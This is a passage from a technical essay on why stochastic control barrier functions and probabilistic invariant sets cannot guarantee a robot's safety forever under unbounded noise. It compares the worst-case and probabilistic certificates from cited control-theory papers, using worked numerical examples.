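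Bounded errors can have the same effect over several steps. If the chance of leaving the safe set within the next m steps is at least ε from every safe state, then the probability of surviving T steps is at most (1 − ε)^⌊T/m⌋, where the brackets mean "round down". For example, a robot that can never be more than 1 metre from an obstacle and loses 10 cm of clearance at each miss will leave the safe set after eleven misses in a row, wherever it starts. If misses are independent with α = 0.01, that happens in a given block of 11 steps with probability 10⁻²². Because this probability is above zero, the robot's chance of staying safe forever is zero.

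### A core that no error can breach

*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) gives a necessary condition for the chance of surviving forever to be positive. Suppose that from every state in a set, some controller can keep the system in that set forever with at least some fixed positive probability. Then the set must contain a robust controlled invariant set, a region where, in every state, some action keeps the next state inside with certainty.

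The chance of surviving forever from any state is an average of the chances at the possible next states, with an exit counting as zero. This average can equal the maximum only if the next state is certain to have the maximum chance too. The states with the highest chance therefore form a region that the system never has to leave.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot on a grid of 16 cells, some of which contain obstacles. When the robot drives forward, it goes straight with probability 80% and drifts to each side with probability 10%. In one cell, the parking cell, the robot stops for good. Their algorithm finds all the positions and orientations from which the robot can avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 90%. This is possible because the robot is at risk only until it reaches the parking cell, which is the robust core.

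Errors with a known bound allow a core in which the robot keeps moving. The induction covers this case, provided the bound is small enough for the robot's motors to cope with. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for neural-network controllers with noisy sensors. If the barrier condition holds at every state for every possible noise value, the system is safe forever with probability 1.

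The core can also be a single point, if the noise vanishes there. Suppose a robot heading for a charging dock must stay within 1 m of it. Its errors are proportional to its distance from the dock, so each step multiplies the distance by 0.5 or 1.3, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.9, so the distance is a supermartingale. If the robot starts 10 cm away, Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 1 m to 10%. The square of the distance is also a supermartingale, because its average factor is 0.97, and this lowers the limit to 1%. Neither limit depends on the length of the run. Zhi and colleagues use the general form of this argument. If the function b in the barrier bound b(x_0) + βT never rises on average from a safe state, β is zero, and the exit probability is at most b(x_0) for a run of any length.

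As Steinhardt and Tedrake objected, most robots still have errors at the point where they come to rest. Zhi and colleagues plan for this with software that first looks for a barrier function that withstands every possible noise value. If it finds none in the time allowed, it looks for a supermartingale. If the resulting guarantee for all time is too weak, it computes bounds for finite missions.

The argument about the best states assumes that a highest chance of survival exists. In open space it may not, because moving further away always helps. Suppose a robot starts 10 cm from an obstacle and retreats 10 cm per step, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 5 cm. If h is the distance in centimetres, the average of e^(−0.8h) stays constant, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever touching the obstacle is at most e^(−8), or 0.03%. This robot has no robust core, because a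 Gaussian error can be arbitrarily large, but it is soon so far away that only an enormous error could bring it back to the obstacle. Robots in a warehouse can't rely on this, because walls limit how far they can retreat.

### Risks with a finite sum

The retreating robot survives because its risk falls quickly. In general, let ε_k be the chance of an exit at step k, given no earlier exit. The chance of surviving forever is the infinite product of 1 − ε_k over all steps. If every ε_k is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the ε_k have a finite sum.

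A designer can try to produce such risks by widening the margin as the mission goes on, as in the schedule α_k = 6δ/(π²k²). For δ = 0.01, the last step of the first hour, k = 36,000, gets

α_k = 0.06/(π² × 36,000²) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻¹².

Calibrating a margin to that level requires about 2 × 10¹¹ recorded errors. Collecting them at ten per second would take almost 700 years, compared with 100 hours for an equal split over a one-hour mission.

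Slower schedules do not solve the problem. As with a finite mission, at least one of the first k steps gets a risk of δ/k or less, so it needs at least k/δ − 1 calibration errors. With δ = 1%, this requirement grows by 100 errors per step, while the robot can add only one of its own errors to the calibration set per step as it drives. If it starts with 3.6 million errors, it reaches a step with an infinite margin by step 36,364 under any schedule, just over half a minute into the second hour.

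If the designer knows that the errors are sub-Gaussian, the schedule works much better. With σ = 2 cm, the formula σ·√(2 ln(1/α_k)) gives a margin of 14.4 cm after an hour and 18.8 cm after a year. The margin still grows without limit, but two walls with a total clearance of 4 m allow a margin of at most 20 cm when a = 0.9. The robot would reach that limit after about 18 years, and from then on no action would satisfy both barrier conditions, which is the form the impossibility result takes in a bounded space.

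### A theorem that promised too much

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; journal version 2021) seemed to provide another exception. It covers continuous-time systems with Brownian noise, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. In a theorem on zero control barrier functions, also known as zeroing barriers, Clark claims that if the controller keeps the expected rate of change of h at or above −h, the system stays in the safe set forever with probability 1.

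This condition is the continuous-time version of enforcing the barrier condition on average. In discrete time, enforcing it on average bounds the probability of leaving the safe set only over a finite horizon. At least five later papers still relied on the stronger claim.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a counterexample to the claim that these functions guarantee safety with probability 1. Let the state x be uncontrolled Brownian motion, and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is above −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds throughout the interior of the safe set. But if x starts at 1 and its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, it has a 32% chance of reaching zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100, and the chance tends to 100% as time increases.

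The original proof made a mistake in an induction. It divided time into intervals according to whether h was above or below some level, and showed that a bound on h carried over from each interval to the next. This proves the bound for all time only if the intervals together cover all time. When Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in the next instant. All the crossing times in the proof then coincide, so the induction cannot extend the bound beyond the first one.

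The same paper had a similar theorem for reciprocal barriers, functions such as 1/h that go to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Its proof used the same induction, but So and colleagues found a different proof, so that theorem stands. They then derived a corrected condition for h itself. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h and σ the size of its noise. The original condition was μ ≥ −h, and the new one is

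μ ≥ σ²/h − h²·φ(h),

where φ can be any increasing function with φ(0) = 0. The important term is σ²/h. With σ = 1, the controller has to push h upward at a rate of about 10 when h is 0.1 and about 100 when h is 0.01.

A push that grows without limit near the edge can still fail if it grows too slowly. For example, So and colleagues prove that with constant noise and a push proportional to 1/√h, the system still has a positive chance of reaching the edge. With a push of σ²/(2h) or more, the system never reaches it, so near the edge the corrected condition requires about twice the minimum push.

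The theorem assumes that the controller can apply unlimited force, which no real motor can, and that it reacts instantly. Cosner and colleagues call the second assumption strong for systems with discrete-time sensing and actuation. A robot that updates its action ten times a second can't respond to noise between updates. At least in a bounded safe set, the probability of leaving the set at each step is then no smaller than some ε > 0, so the chance of staying in it forever is again zero.

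### Safe at each time, or safe throughout

Some papers on unbounded noise do give guarantees without a time limit, using probabilistic invariant sets. The term has two definitions, which differ in the order of "for every step" and "with probability".

In the first, a system that starts in the set S satisfies

P(x_k is in S) ≥ 1 − ρ for every k,

where ρ is the permitted risk. In the second, which Gao and colleagues use, the probability covers the whole run:

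P(x_k is in S for every k up to T) ≥ 1 − ρ.

The example with unit Gaussian noise shows how much the two definitions differ. With u_k = 0, the state is in the interval |x| < 1 with probability 68.3% at every step, so the interval meets the first definition with ρ = 31.7% and no time limit. Under the second definition, the same ρ covers only one step. The first definition lets the system leave the set and come back, which is reasonable if leaving means a room gets slightly too warm, but not if it means a robot hits someone.

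*Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* (Wang, Hoang and Gros, 2024) uses robust control tools to compute sets of the first kind. It takes an ellipsoid that contains a single disturbance with probability at least 1 − ρ, treats it as a hard bound on the disturbance, and computes a robust invariant set for it. For the linear systems in the paper, the error between the real and planned states is then in this set with probability at least 1 − ρ at each time. Disturbances outside the ellipsoid still occur, so the calculation doesn't guarantee that the error stays in the set for a whole run.

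In 10,000 simulated runs of a power converter, with a permitted violation probability of ρ = 20% at each step, the state broke its limits in only 2% of cases on average during the first nine steps. The paper attributes the gap between 2% and 20% to the method's use of only the mean and covariance of the noise. With two state variables, this gives an ellipse with a radius of 3.2 standard deviations, while 1.8 would be enough for Gaussian noise. The 20% limit is a weak guarantee for whole runs. If violations were independent and happened at the permitted rate, only 13% of runs would get through nine steps without one.

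Gao and colleagues apply the second definition to a room whose temperature must stay between 23 and 28 °C, with a Gaussian disturbance every minute. From any starting temperature in that range, their controller keeps it there for 50 minutes with probability at least 98%. If it succeeds, the same guarantee applies to the next 50 minutes, because the temperature is still in range. Over repeated periods, the guaranteed probability falls to 56% for a day and almost zero for a year.

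### Why data cannot supply the worst case

A robust core needs a bound that no error will ever exceed. No finite set of recorded errors can provide one, because if the errors are exchangeable and have a continuous distribution, the next error exceeds all n recorded ones with probability 1/(n + 1).

Engineers often add a safety factor, for example by doubling the largest recorded error. How much this helps depends on how quickly the probability of larger errors falls, so choosing a factor requires an assumption about errors beyond those recorded. With 999 recorded errors, the next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that it exceeds twice the largest is below one in a million. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², that chance is 1 in 4,000, so doubling the bound makes misses only four times rarer.

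Very rare causes of error are harder still. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 10 million chance that a reflection blinds the robot's sensor. A calibration set of 3.6 million independent steps has a 70% chance of containing no such event. The robot would encounter about 32 such events in a year of continuous driving.

Robust control can take its error bound from a physical limit instead of data. In the forklift example, a mechanical speed limiter that keeps every vehicle below 3 m/s would rule out errors above 30 cm in a tenth of a second, if vehicle motion is the only source of large errors. No amount of driving data could establish this bound, but an engineer can check it by inspecting the limiter. However, such a large bound requires a wide margin. With q = 30 cm and a = 0.9, the robot stops 3 m from every obstacle, compared with 50 cm when q = 5 cm.

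### Two certificates compared

In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop both worst-case and probabilistic guarantees in one framework. For linear systems, they search jointly for a feedback rule and an ellipsoidal safe set. If the disturbances have a known bound, their first method enforces the barrier condition for every disturbance within it, which guarantees safety for all time. If the disturbances are unbounded, their second method enforces the condition on average and uses Ville's inequality to bound the probability of leaving the safe set within T steps.

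They tested the two methods on different systems. For the probabilistic one, they simulated a pendulum that had to stay near upright for 100 steps, or one second, with Gaussian noise. Of 500 runs, 91% stayed safe. They acknowledge that the theoretical bound is conservative. With the parameters they report, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for all 100 steps is at most 0.2^100, which is practically zero. Better parameters could not raise it above about 40%, because the noise in the pendulum's speed alone lowers the guaranteed probability by almost 1% at each step.

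The robust method was tested on a simulated system with two state variables, where a task controller kept pushing the state towards one corner of the safe square. A safety filter kept the state inside the square in all 50 runs of 100 steps. But the largest disturbance was 0.5% of the distance from the centre of the square to its edge, while the noise in the pendulum's speed had a standard deviation of almost 10% of the speed limit. The better result may be due as much to the smaller disturbances as to the method.

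Applying both certificates to the same system gives a fairer comparison. Take the example x_{k+1} = u_k + d_k again, with |x| < 1 as the safe set, but now let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.2. The state starts at zero and the controller always chooses u_k = 0. The table shows the guaranteed probability of staying safe under four different assumptions, including a conformal one that uses the largest of 999 recorded errors as its bound. (That error is almost certainly below 1, as the argument requires.)

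| Assumption about the noise | 100 steps | One hour | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never larger than 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 99.994% | 98% | 0 |
| Exchangeable with 999 recorded errors | 91% | 2.7% | 0 |
| Average zero, variance 0.04 | 1.7% | practically 0 | 0 |

The last row is the probabilistic certificate of Fochesato and colleagues, which here equals 0.96^T. It is weak because it uses only the variance of the noise. A disturbance that is just over 1 in size on 4% of steps and zero otherwise has almost the same variance, and under it the system would survive with a probability of about 0.96^T. The certificate must cover this case even when the actual noise is Gaussian.

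The robust certificate in the first row assumes that the noise never exceeds 0.9, and under that assumption its guarantee is far better than the others. If the noise is actually Gaussian, the proof is still correct but the assumption is false. The noise then exceeds 0.9 once every four hours on average, and the system leaves the safe set after 48 hours on average.

Gao and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. They compute a robust set for a system with two state variables, assuming that neither component of the disturbance exceeds 0.05. They then cut off Gaussian noise at the same value and compute a larger set, from which the system can stay safe forever with probability 80%. The cutoff is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero. Without it, the disturbance would exceed the assumed bound at about one step in four. For Gaussian noise without a cutoff, they compute guarantees for at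 most five steps.

### What happens when the premise is wrong

A false bound doesn't always lead to an immediate failure. Fochesato and colleagues show that if the real disturbances can be 20% larger than the assumed bound, their linear system stays in a set 20% larger in every direction. The designer still needs a bound on the real disturbances to know whether the larger set contains dangerous states, as with the enlarged safe set of input-to-state safety.

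Probabilistic guarantees also depend on premises, such as exchangeable errors or a known variance, but they differ from worst-case guarantees in how the remaining doubt adds up over time. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the speed limiters work and that nothing else can cause an error above 30 cm. If the engineer is right, every step of every mission is safe. The 5% doubt applies once, to the whole life of the robot, whereas a 5% miss rate applies again at every step.

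This holds only while the facts behind the bound stay the same. Someone may remove a limiter or bring in a faster vehicle. If each year has an independent 1% chance of such a change, the probability that none occurs is about 90% over ten years and 37% over a century. The all-time guarantee then decays too, but with each year rather than each tenth of a second. Regular inspections can slow this decay further if they find the change before an error exceeds the old bound.

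*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* objects that known bounds are uncommon in practice. For a pedestrian or a slippery floor, there may be nothing like a speed limiter to inspect for a bound. A designer can then pick a very large bound, which may leave the filter without an acceptable action, or a moderate one, which may be false. With the moderate bound, the robust proof gives no probability that the robot stays safe.
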